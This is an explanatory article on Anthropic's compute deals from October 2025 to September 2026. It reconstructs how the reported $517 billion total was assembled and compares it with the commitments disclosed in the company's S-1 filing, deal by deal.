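# Anthropic's $517 billion in compute deals, October 2025 to September 2026

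## What an AI company buys when it buys compute

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic made computing deals that could cost it up to $517 billion. The figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (September 6, 2026). ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) repeated it two days later and gave the total capacity as 14.8 gigawatts. Anthropic has since reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment to its stock market filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

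Compute means the chips, data centers and electric power that companies use to train and run AI models. A company can buy it at several stages of completion. A contract may cover an empty building with a power supply, or servers that are already running. The $517 billion includes both kinds of deal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what each kind covers.

### Why Anthropic needs so many chips

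Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Some customers pay a monthly subscription, but most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers on usage-based fees.

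An AI company uses chips to train models and to answer users. Training sets the values of the billions of adjustable numbers that make up a model. The chips run text through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, change the numbers slightly and repeat the process. This can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the company pays for all of it before the model brings in any revenue. Answering users, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per answer than training, but the chips must run a calculation through the model for every token they produce, so the bill grows with the number of customers and how much each one asks for.

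Coding tools have raised that second bill. Claude Code writes and edits software for a user, and one instruction can set off a long series of steps, each of which uses tokens. The Information attributes Anthropic's rush for capacity to unexpected demand in 2026 for Claude Code and for Cowork, a similar tool for office work.

The sources don't clearly show how the spending divides between the two jobs. Herrera and Kahn put the first-half cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion and computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion, for a total of $12.1 billion. But Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports a total of only $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure from the same filing. The research figure may include salaries and other costs. If the $2.4 billion is right, about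 $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion paid for something other than serving customers, presumably mostly research and training.

Both jobs can use the same chips, so a shortage forces a choice between them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* quotes a discussion in which Greg Brockman, the president of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said his company has to decide which models to train and which products to expand.

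### The layers of supply

The bottom layer is land with electric power. A data center can draw power from the public grid or from generators built for that site alone, which the industry calls "bring your own power". Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas-fired bring-your-own capacity in the United States. Some of Anthropic's planned facilities will rely on on-site gas generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel. Developers build power plants only for customers who commit for many years, and Global Data Center Hub notes that certain power and data center agreements run for 20 years.

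The building comes next, and most of it is electrical and cooling equipment. Electricity arrives from the grid at around 34,500 volts, and transformers step it down to 415 volts before it reaches the racks, the metal frames that hold the servers. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. The company that uses the building may not own it. In August 2026, the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, agreed to own and fund a set of US data centers that Anthropic rents (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

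The chips go in after that, and they are usually the costliest layer. Anthropic uses four families:

- Nvidia GPUs. A graphics processing unit was originally a chip for drawing images. It performs a great many simple calculations at once, which is also what a language model requires.
- AMD GPUs, from Nvidia's main competitor in this kind of chip.
- Google TPUs, or tensor processing units, which Google designed specifically for AI.
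- Amazon Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

Software that runs well on one family of chips needs rewriting to run well on another. Anthropic has spent years on a program that decides which work goes to which chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company sees it as a way to lower costs and depend less on any single supplier. Global Data Center Hub adds that, with a mix of chips, a building leased today can take whichever ones are available when it is finished. This probably overstates the flexibility. Nvidia is planning equipment that would let one rack draw 500 kilowatts, ten times the older load, on an 800-volt direct current supply. A hall designed for the older racks may need new wiring and cooling before it can hold many of the new ones.

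Chips in racks need a network, storage, software and staff before they can work as a computer. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the network between them must be very fast. Software schedules the work, and staff replace parts as they fail. Some companies sell this operating layer separately. Fluidstack, for example, both develops and operates data centers for Anthropic.

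The top level is a finished cloud service, in which the supplier owns or rents everything underneath and the customer connects over a network and starts work. Anthropic buys this kind of service at Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that belongs to SpaceX's AI division, xAI. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, this gives Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs that are already installed and running.

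### The gigawatt as a measure of size

Companies describe data centers by the power they can draw. Every chip needs electricity, but chip counts are hard to compare because speed varies across the four families and from one generation to the next. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a typical nuclear reactor (Mueller, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*, US Department of Energy, 2021). Running all 14.8 GW in the September tally at full load would take roughly fifteen reactors. The research firm BloombergNEF puts the current demand of all US data centers at 56.1 GW.

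Colossus 1 allows a rough conversion from power to chips. Augment gives its capacity as 300 megawatts, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) has nearly the same numbers. Dividing that capacity by Colossus 1's 220,000 GPUs gives about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, one gigawatt supports around 730,000 GPUs.

Gigawatts are an imprecise measure of compute. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a gigawatt that opens in 2028 should provide more compute than one that opened in 2025. Suppliers also differ in whether they count all the power entering the site or only what reaches the servers.

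### Which layers each deal includes

| Kind of deal | Power and building | Chips | Network and operations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center lease | Yes | No | Sometimes | The sites that Macquarie and GIC fund |
| Chip purchase or lease | No | Yes | No | Up to 2 GW of AMD GPUs |
| Anthropic Direct | Yes, from partners | Yes, on a separate lease | Yes, from partners | Dedicated facilities with chips that Anthropic leases itself |
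| Cloud contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Colossus 1 |

Anthropic Direct is the company's name for putting the layers together itself. It leases the chips and houses them in dedicated facilities that partners build and run. In a cloud contract, one supplier provides all of this for a single price.

The price per gigawatt differs so much between renting a finished data center and building one that an average across such deals would not describe any of them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a 3.2 GW data center that OpenAI plans in Georgia, at a cost of at least $30 billion before any GPUs or other hardware. According to Augment, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, or $15 billion a year. Two years of that rent would equal OpenAI's minimum budget in Georgia, for less than a tenth of the power. The higher price doesn't make Colossus 1 a bad deal, because the rent covers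 the chips and their upkeep, the capacity was available at once, and the owner gets only about three years of income from the contract, which ends in May 2029.

Capacity can also be counted twice. Anthropic and AMD plan to have AMD's GPUs running in 2027 in data centers they have yet to choose. If the chips go into a building that Anthropic leases under another contract, the same gigawatts will appear in two announcements.

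Even totals drawn from the same document can differ, depending on what they include. On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic's filing became public, Fortune published two totals. Forlini put the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Herrera and Kahn reached as much as $750 billion by including chip leases. Global Data Center Hub says the circulating totals differ because they measure different layers.

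### The kinds of supplier

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, with data centers around the world and many thousands of customers. The three that matter most here are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud business is Amazon Web Services (AWS). They can supply every layer, and Amazon and Google also design chips. They also develop AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own computing needs first, and that as suppliers they may learn things about its business that help them compete.

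A neocloud is a younger cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda or Nscale. It offers fewer services than a hyperscaler and often leases its buildings.

Data center developers find land, secure power and put up the building, then lease it to a tenant. Some started in other businesses, such as Riot Platforms, which began by mining bitcoin, another business that needs a lot of cheap electricity. Riot has an agreement with Anthropic for 191 megawatts at $9.1 billion, according to ServerNews.

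These categories are loose. SpaceX is a rocket company but also rents out GPUs, and Fluidstack is even harder to classify. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, customized for Anthropic's own work. That seems to make Fluidstack a developer, but ServerNews lists the same $50 billion among Anthropic's cloud rentals.

### Revenue, expenses and the prospectus

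Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that last year's total is a poor measure of its current size, so the company has often reported run-rate revenue instead, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collects the company's stated figures, which were about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. In another post, Willison (2026) quotes the formula, which Reuters Breakingviews got from an unnamed source. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds one month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. For instance, $3 billion of usage sales over 28 days and $500 million of subscriptions in a month would give a run rate of $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45 billion.

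The May run rate is fairly consistent with the accounts. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, which would come to $46.4 billion over four quarters. But a run rate is a projection. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was about $16.3 billion, and customers who pay by use can cut back quickly. Manton Reece (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic submits draft to go public* by comparing Anthropic with ordinary software companies, whose subscription revenue is steadier.

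Accountants separate operating expenses from capital expenditure. An operating expense is a cost of running the business, such as wages or cloud rental, and it reduces profit in the period when the company uses the service. Capital expenditure buys something that lasts, and its cost reduces profit gradually. A company that buys a $100,000 server and expects to use it for five years might record $20,000 of expense each year.

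Anthropic rents most of its compute, so the cost appears mainly as an operating expense. In the first half of 2026, it had $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense and spent only $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub. Renting spares the company from finding the money to build, but renting extra compute raises its expenses immediately. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the third, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after $5 billion of short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of that compute presumably helped earn the higher revenue, so the loss cannot simply be attributed to it.

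These figures are public because Anthropic decided to sell shares. US law requires a company to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the public. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which sets out the company's finances, its important contracts and the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, published the document on October 26 and amended it several times in November. Its shares began trading on November 19 after the largest IPO ever, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

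A prospectus is better evidence than a journalist's tally because the company has the contracts and can be sued over false statements. But the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Auditors had checked the annual accounts for 2023 to 2025 but not those for the first half of 2026, when most of the growth in commitments took place. Anthropic also left its total committed spending blank in the October version.

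## What the $517 billion figure counts

Reporters at The Information added up the $517 billion total from public statements and earlier news stories, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter post *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*. Anthropic did not publish the total itself. Some of the prices in it came from leaks. Google and Anthropic gave no price when they announced their partnership in April 2026, and the $200 billion figure for the deal comes from The Information's own reporting, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*.

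The $900.9 billion figure in Anthropic's filing has since superseded the September estimate. But several outlets repeated the estimate without its qualifications, so readers could easily mistake it for an amount Anthropic had agreed to pay.

### How an upper limit became a commitment

The Information's article gave the cost as up to $517 billion, though its headline said Anthropic had clinched $517 billion in deals. Parekh quotes the article's description of the 14.8 GW as capacity that Anthropic "could tap over the next several years". The $517 billion is therefore the most Anthropic could pay if its suppliers deliver all the capacity and it uses that capacity for the full term. The 14.8 GW figure is a minimum, because The Information wrote "at least" before it.

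Parekh lists the SpaceX deal at up to $45 billion over three years, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so Anthropic could end up paying only a small part of that ceiling.

On September 8, ServerNews wrote that Anthropic had signed agreements worth about $517 billion for 14.8 GW that it will use in the coming years. ServerNews replaced the original "up to" with "about" and "could tap" with "will use", and dropped "at least". It kept one of the original caveats, that there may be other, unreported deals.

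A week later, Scott (2026) told investors in *Anthropic's $517 Billion Compute Spending Spree Points To Big Wins* that Anthropic had agreed to spend $517 billion "over the 11 months through the end of August". Anthropic made the deals in those eleven months, but the payments run for years, and in a few cases for two decades. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts actual spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $517 billion would last about thirteen years.

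The Information also used looser wording in October, when its summary of *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* referred to $530 billion of data center leasing deals that Anthropic had signed. Judging by its size, this figure seems to be an update of the September total. If so, "leasing" is a poor description, because the September deals included cloud contracts and chip purchases as well as buildings.

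### Adding up the parts

Most of the table below follows Parekh's breakdown. The prices of the smaller deals come from separate reports: TeraWulf's from Mullick (2026), *Anthropic signs $19 billion AI data center lease with TeraWulf*; Riot's from Moadel (2026), *Riot Platforms Soars 17% on $9.1B Anthropic Data Center Deal*; and Volta's (it has a data center contract in Norway) from Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. The Akamai price is the least certain. It comes from a post on a small news site, *Anthropic’s $1.8B Akamai Deal Signals Compute Hunger*, which also notes that Akamai did not name its customer.

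| Supplier | Reported cost | Reported capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google | Over $300 billion across about ten years | 11 GW |
| Microsoft | At least $30 billion | About 1 GW |
| SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | 0.3 GW at Colossus 1 |
| Lambda and Nscale | $80 billion | At least 0.46 GW |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | No figure |
| AMD | No figure in September | Up to 2 GW |
| TeraWulf | About $19 billion | Up to 0.401 GW |
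| Riot | $9.1 billion | 0.191 GW |
| Volta | $10 billion | No figure |
| Akamai | $1.8 billion | No figure |
| CoreWeave | No figure | No figure |

What follows is a reconstruction. It can rule out some combinations of deals, but it can't prove which ones The Information used.

The first five rows add up to $505 billion, about $12 billion short of $517 billion. If those rows are right, The Information's total can't include TeraWulf's $19 billion or the cost of AMD's chips, which is over $20 billion. The AMD price became public only on September 29, when Reuters described a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in a story that KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

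Riot, Volta and Akamai together cost $20.9 billion, so they can't all be in the gap either. Adding only Volta and Akamai brings the total to $516.8 billion, which rounds to the published number. Adding only Riot and Akamai brings it to $515.9 billion. The Volta version fits better, and The Information may have left out TeraWulf and Riot because both are landlords, whose buildings still need servers. But that rule would be inconsistent, because Parekh includes Fluidstack's $50 billion, which is also for data centers.

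The match could also be a coincidence. "Over $300 billion" and "at least $30 billion" have no upper limit, and a few billion dollars more in either would fill much of the gap. A quite different set of deals comes almost as close, at about $515 billion. It leaves out Fluidstack and includes TeraWulf, Riot, Volta, Akamai and AMD's chips at $20 billion. That version is less likely, because the AMD price was not yet public.

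In the largest row, the $300 billion is the sum of Google's reported $200 billion and Amazon's $100 billion. The "about ten years" fits only the Amazon deal, since the Google deal runs for five. Converge Digest lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW from Google and the chip company Broadcom, which accounts for 10 of the row's 11 GW. The remaining gigawatt may be an earlier expansion of Anthropic's supply of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Daily AI Bites' *The $30 Billion Bet* dates to October 2025. That would fit the figure of 1 GW of TPUs for 2026 that Scott attributes to Broadcom.

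The capacity column adds up to more than the published total, while the cost column adds up to less. The deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Nscale and TeraWulf alone come to about 14.9 GW, slightly above the published 14.8 GW. Adding SpaceX, Riot and Lambda would bring the sum to 15.7 GW, without counting Fluidstack, Volta, Akamai or CoreWeave. Some of these deals must be missing from the published total or included under another supplier's name.

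Lambda is probably one of those missing from the power total. Parekh gives at least 460 megawatts for Lambda and Nscale together, but Channel Insider gives the same figure for Nscale alone, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* puts Lambda's site at roughly 350 megawatts. So the cost total seems to include Lambda's $35 billion, while the power total omits its megawatts. SpaceX is harder to judge. Replacing TeraWulf with SpaceX in the sum gives 14.76 GW, which rounds to 14.8. But the 11 GW and 1 GW entries are round numbers, and an error of a few hundred megawatts in either could hide or create such a match.

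The cost and capacity totals don't cover the same deals, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a reliable cost per gigawatt. AMD's 2 GW are apparently in the capacity total with no cost attached, while Fluidstack's $50 billion is in the cost total with no known capacity. The division gives about $35 billion per gigawatt, well below the $50 billion or more that Parekh gives as the usual cost of building a gigawatt of AI computing capacity, but that difference doesn't show that Anthropic got a bargain.

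### Chips in one deal, the building in another

Anthropic may put some of its AMD chips in a data center that is counted separately in the total, such as TeraWulf's in Hawesville, Kentucky. Adding the two deals would then give 2.4 GW, although no more than 2 GW of AMD chips would ever run. There is no public sign that Anthropic has chosen Hawesville, but using any other building in the total would cause the same double counting.

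Anthropic would owe AMD for the chips and TeraWulf for the building, so it is correct to add the two costs. Adding the gigawatts from both deals, however, can count the same capacity twice.

Adding up deals counts some money twice when one supplier's price already covers what it pays another. At Lambda's site in Nueces County, Texas, Hut 8 is building the data center, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda supplies the finished computing service, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal*. Anthropic pays Lambda, and some of that money presumably goes on to Nvidia and Hut 8. Adding the value of Hut 8's lease to Lambda's $35 billion would therefore count some of the same money twice. The mistake would have been easy to make because Hut 8 announced a 15-year lease for 352 megawatts at the site on July 20 without naming the tenant, and for about six weeks nothing public connected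 it to Anthropic. The reported parts of the $517 billion don't include Hut 8, so The Information seems to have avoided this mistake.

How the total counts Google and Broadcom is less clear. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and delivers the physical chips. In May, Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) listed $63 billion that Anthropic would pay Broadcom by 2027, on top of Google's $200 billion. Adding that $63 billion would bring the first five rows of the table to $568 billion, well over the published total, so The Information either left Broadcom out or treated it as part of the Google deal. ServerNews described the $200 billion as a deal for the supply of TPUs, including ones that Anthropic can use without Google's direct involvement, which suggests an overlap. But the draft prospectus lists Google and Broadcom separately, at a combined $272.3 billion, so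 The Information's Google figure was too low if it was meant to cover both.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar complaint about the industry. Zuhair's *Some of These AI Deals Seem a Little Bit Fishy*, an article about a wave of deals led by OpenAI, reports Amodei's view that companies may be "double counting" their data center investments.

### What the total leaves out

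The count starts in October 2025, when Anthropic already had some capacity. ServerNews cites an anonymous source who put it at 1 to 2 GW. *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) includes a chart showing 1.4 GW in 2025, which is within that range. Adding this capacity to the 14.8 GW would give a total of roughly 16 to 17 GW, if none of the later deals renewed or replaced older ones.

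The total also excludes letters of intent, which set out the main terms of an expected deal but usually don't oblige either party to complete it. According to ServerNews, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen with American developers for data center leases. Some of these could become contracts worth billions of dollars. *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, October 2026) reports that, according to the draft prospectus, up to $150 billion of compute deals were still in negotiation, a large amount compared with what Anthropic had already signed.

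Reporters also can't count deals they haven't heard about, and they may see only part of the deals they have heard about. The draft prospectus put possible spending with SpaceX at up to $84.5 billion, nearly twice the September figure. The press figures for Amazon and Microsoft were much closer, too low by about $10 billion and less than $2 billion respectively.

Scott's figures for Broadcom point to another possible gap. According to them, Anthropic will deploy 1 GW of TPUs in 2026, 5 GW in 2027 and a further 10 GW in 2028. Those 16 GW, from one family of chips, exceed the whole September total. Scott gives these figures alongside the $517 billion without mentioning the conflict. Broadcom was most likely describing chips it expects to deliver, including some that Anthropic had not yet ordered in any deal known to the press. The figures are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of further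 contracts.

Reuters reported on September 29 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to its draft prospectus. That sum covers only six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and SpaceX's xAI. It excludes Lambda, Nscale, Fluidstack and TeraWulf, whose deals the press had put at about $149 billion in total. The sum is close to The Information's $517 billion because the draft has larger amounts for some suppliers and leaves others out, so the match does not confirm The Information's figure.

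### The $180 billion plan

Nine months before the September article, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. The $517 billion total is nearly three times that amount, but the two figures measure different things. ServerNews and Scott both compared them, and Scott presented the new total as a large overshoot.

The $180 billion was a forecast of what Anthropic would spend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) reports that at least $80 billion of it was for running Claude on the servers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Another $100 billion was for training, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic expects to pay Amazon, Google, and Microsoft $80B+ total*. A figure of about $200 billion has also circulated, taken from the most optimistic of Anthropic's mid-December 2025 forecasts, as The Information described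 them in a passage that Parekh quoted in an earlier post.

The September total has no end date. It counts the full value of every contract, including years of payments after 2029, on the assumption that Anthropic uses all the compute it contracted for. It also covers data centers built for Anthropic, which a budget for rented servers might not include.

A fairer comparison would count only the payments due by the end of 2029. The Google deal starts in 2027, so three of its five years fall in that period. If Anthropic pays in equal yearly amounts, that is $120 billion. On the same assumption, Amazon's ten-year deal, which began in the spring of 2026, comes to about $37 billion. The SpaceX contract ends in May 2029, so all $45 billion counts. These three deals total $202 billion, which is already more than the plan. The deals with Microsoft, Lambda, Nscale and Fluidstack total $160 billion.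 Even if Anthropic paid all of that by the end of 2029, the sum would be $362 billion.

On these figures, the deals outgrew the plan by a factor of two at most. The factor is probably smaller, because suppliers add capacity gradually and payments should be lower in the early years than an equal split implies.

Demand explains much of the change. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about fivefold between the forecast and May 2026, and the company needed far more capacity to serve its customers. The forecast came after the first deals in the September total, including Microsoft's, and presumably allowed for them, so the $180 billion and the $517 billion overlap, and adding them would count some spending twice.

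### How the total grew

More than two-thirds of the $505 billion dates from April and May 2026. The running totals below cover only the five priced rows at the top of the table and add each deal in the month its price became public.

- **October 2025:** Google expands Anthropic's supply of TPUs. There is no separate price for this deal.
- **November 2025:** Fluidstack, which Fortune (2025) covered on November 12, and Microsoft, which Business Chief's *How US$25bn from Amazon Can Advance Anthropic’s AI Strategy* places in the same month. Running total: $80 billion.
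- **April 2026:** Google and Broadcom, still without a public price, and Amazon, the subject of Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Running total: $180 billion.
- **May 2026:** SpaceX. The Information also reports the price of the Google deal. Running total: $425 billion.
- **July 2026:** TeraWulf. The running total does not change.
- **August 2026:** Riot, then Nscale. AMD and Volta had also made their deals by the end of the month. Running total: $470 billion.
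- **September 1, 2026:** The Next Web (2026) covers the Lambda deal, which Parekh dates to August. Running total: $505 billion.

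## The cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about 12 of the 14.8 GW in the September tally. Anthropic gets this capacity through cloud contracts, in which it commits to spending a set amount over several years. The supplier builds the data centers, buys the chips, runs the servers and keeps ownership. The research group Epoch AI notes that Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses.

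An ordinary cloud customer rents servers by the hour and can stop at any time. No supplier would build a gigawatt of capacity for one customer on those terms, because it has to order chips and electrical equipment long before it can charge for them. A multi-year commitment makes the investment safer, and in return the customer can expect a lower price and a claim on capacity that others also want. Even with that commitment, the supplier is paid only as it delivers each block of capacity, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

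Companies tend to put different kinds of figures in one sentence when they announce these deals, so the table lists them separately. "Up to 5 gigawatts" is the most capacity the customer can take, "committing $100 billion" is a promise to pay, and a date by which the companies "expect" capacity is a forecast.

| Deal | Ceiling | Promised spending | Chips | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
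| Google, October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs | "Tens of billions of dollars" | TPUs | Well over 1 GW in 2026 |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion | Nvidia GPUs | No date announced |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | Several gigawatts | No figure | Next-generation TPUs | From 2027 |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | More than $100 billion over ten years | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |

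The November 2 version of Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer numbers, with minimums of $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. By Sean's count, together these make up 31% of all the compute and infrastructure spending Anthropic had signed for, a small share given that the three companies supply most of the gigawatts in the September tally. The share is probably low partly because these are minimums, and using all the capacity would cost more.

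### Google and Broadcom

In October 2025, Anthropic said it planned to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, and Google Cloud (2025) described the same plan. Neither company gave an exact price. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the deal as Google reserving part of its future TPU supply for Anthropic, with all the work staying inside Google's cloud.

Google's newest TPU at the time was Ironwood, the seventh generation. According to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026), Google connects 64 of these chips with copper cable into a unit it calls a cube, then uses optical links to join the cubes into pods of up to 9,216 chips. Google can redirect the optical links to route around a failure. One million chips would fill about 108 pods.

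The second agreement, on April 6, 2026, was bigger. Anthropic (2026) called it the company's most significant compute commitment to date and said most of the new capacity would be in the United States, but did not give an exact number of gigawatts.

Broadcom put Anthropic's new capacity at around 3.5 GW in a securities filing the same day, according to Pattanaik's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (2026). *S&C Advises Broadcom on 3.5GW TPU-Based AI Compute Collaboration* (2026), from Broadcom's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, specifies that the 3.5 GW is the part of the total that Anthropic will reach "through Broadcom". If the press is right that the whole agreement covers 5 GW, Google supplies about 1.5 GW without going through Broadcom.

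Broadcom has this role because it helps Google make TPUs. Google decides how the chip carries out calculations. Broadcom helps turn that plan into a physical design that a factory can produce, including the circuits that move data on and off the chip, and then supplies the chips. Under its April agreements with Google, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of TPUs and provide networking and other parts for Google's AI racks through 2031. A delay at Broadcom could hold up Anthropic's capacity even in a building that Google owns. Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic.

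How much Anthropic has committed to pay Google is still unclear. The Information reported in May that the commitment was $200 billion over five years, but the October version of the filing gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, warns that the two figures may not cover the same agreements, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the press report was wrong.

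Some of the difference could come from another item in the filing, Anthropic's agreement to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031 at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Google is one of the providers. Adding the low end of that estimate to the latest Google minimum gives $246.3 billion. The reported $200 billion is between the minimum alone and this sum, so it may include some of the later capacity.

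The gap could also come from how the companies split the work. Sean calls the Google contract a hosting deal, which suggests Google may house and run some TPUs that Anthropic pays for separately. The Google minimum would then exclude the cost of those chips, while the press figure might include it.

Converge Digest wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had access to more than a gigawatt of active TPU capacity, but elsewhere in the same article it described the gigawatt as a target for the year. The capacity from the April agreement doesn't start to arrive until 2027.

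### Amazon

Amazon was already Anthropic's main supplier before October 2025. Anthropic committed in March 2024 to use Amazon's AI chips, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That November, Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner. By the time the two companies expanded the deal in April 2026, Anthropic was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

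The new agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations. A contract this long needs that option because the chips Amazon installs in 2026 will be badly out of date by 2036. According to Amazon, the deal also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. AI systems also need processors of this kind, for example to prepare training data and run the programs that Claude writes.

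Anthropic's $100 billion commitment probably doesn't pay for all 5 GW for ten years. If it did, Anthropic would pay $20 billion per gigawatt over the decade. Parekh puts the usual cost of building a gigawatt at $50 billion or more, so 5 GW would cost Amazon at least $250 billion before electricity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says its chips offer "significantly lower cost". But even at half the usual cost, Amazon would spend at least $125 billion on construction, which is more than Anthropic has promised to pay.

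The $100 billion must therefore be a minimum, and using the full 5 GW for most of the decade would cost Anthropic far more. The filing's $110.0 billion for Amazon is also a minimum, which supports this. The September tally seems to include all 5 GW but only $100 billion of cost, so its total of "up to $517 billion" uses a figure for Amazon that is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

Anthropic expected a meaningful amount of the capacity within three months and nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026. The announcement doesn't make clear whether that gigawatt includes the million chips already in use, but it probably doesn't, because Anthropic describes the whole 5 GW as new capacity. The agreement also adds computers in Asia and Europe to serve users there.

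The best-known site is Project Rainier, a group of connected data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Its main campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $11 billion, according to Converge Digest. It opened with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and Amazon says no AI cluster was larger at the time.

Amazon groups 64 of these chips into an UltraServer, where they share about 6 terabytes of memory. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would fill that memory. Smaller models leave room for the text users are working on, so one UltraServer can often answer a request without waiting for data from another. For training, a second network connects the UltraServers, including those in different buildings.

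Anthropic also influences how Amazon designs its chips. Its engineers talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, about how Trainium performs when training Claude. This should make later Trainium chips better suited to Claude. It also gives Anthropic more reason to stay with Amazon, since that work would be less useful on another company's chips.

### Microsoft

The Microsoft deal is the smallest of the three and has the most confusing wording. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to contract "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". Microsoft used the same wording. Read literally, it means the gigawatt is on top of whatever the $30 billion buys. But in the September tally, the $30 billion and the gigawatt seem to be the price and size of a single purchase. Axios' *Anthropic lands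 $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) instead reports that Anthropic agreed to buy up to 1 GW from Azure, plus "a similar amount" of compute.

The literal reading fits the prices best. At the rate Anthropic pays for Colossus 1, $30 billion would rent 300 megawatts for two years. That rate may be unusually high, but even at half that rate, $30 billion would rent a full gigawatt for little more than a year.

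Azure will run Claude on two generations of Nvidia hardware, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Each pairs a general-purpose processor (Grace or Vera) with a GPU (Blackwell or Rubin). Nvidia also joined the agreement. Its engineers and Anthropic's will adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia will consider Claude's requirements when it designs new ones.

Anthropic appears to have enlarged the deal since then. The $44.9 billion minimum in the filing is about 50% more than the announced $30 billion. In the draft prospectus that Reuters described in late September 2026, the Microsoft figure was still within $2 billion of the original. Anthropic may have taken up some of the additional capacity between the draft and the published filing, or the two documents may have measured the commitment differently.

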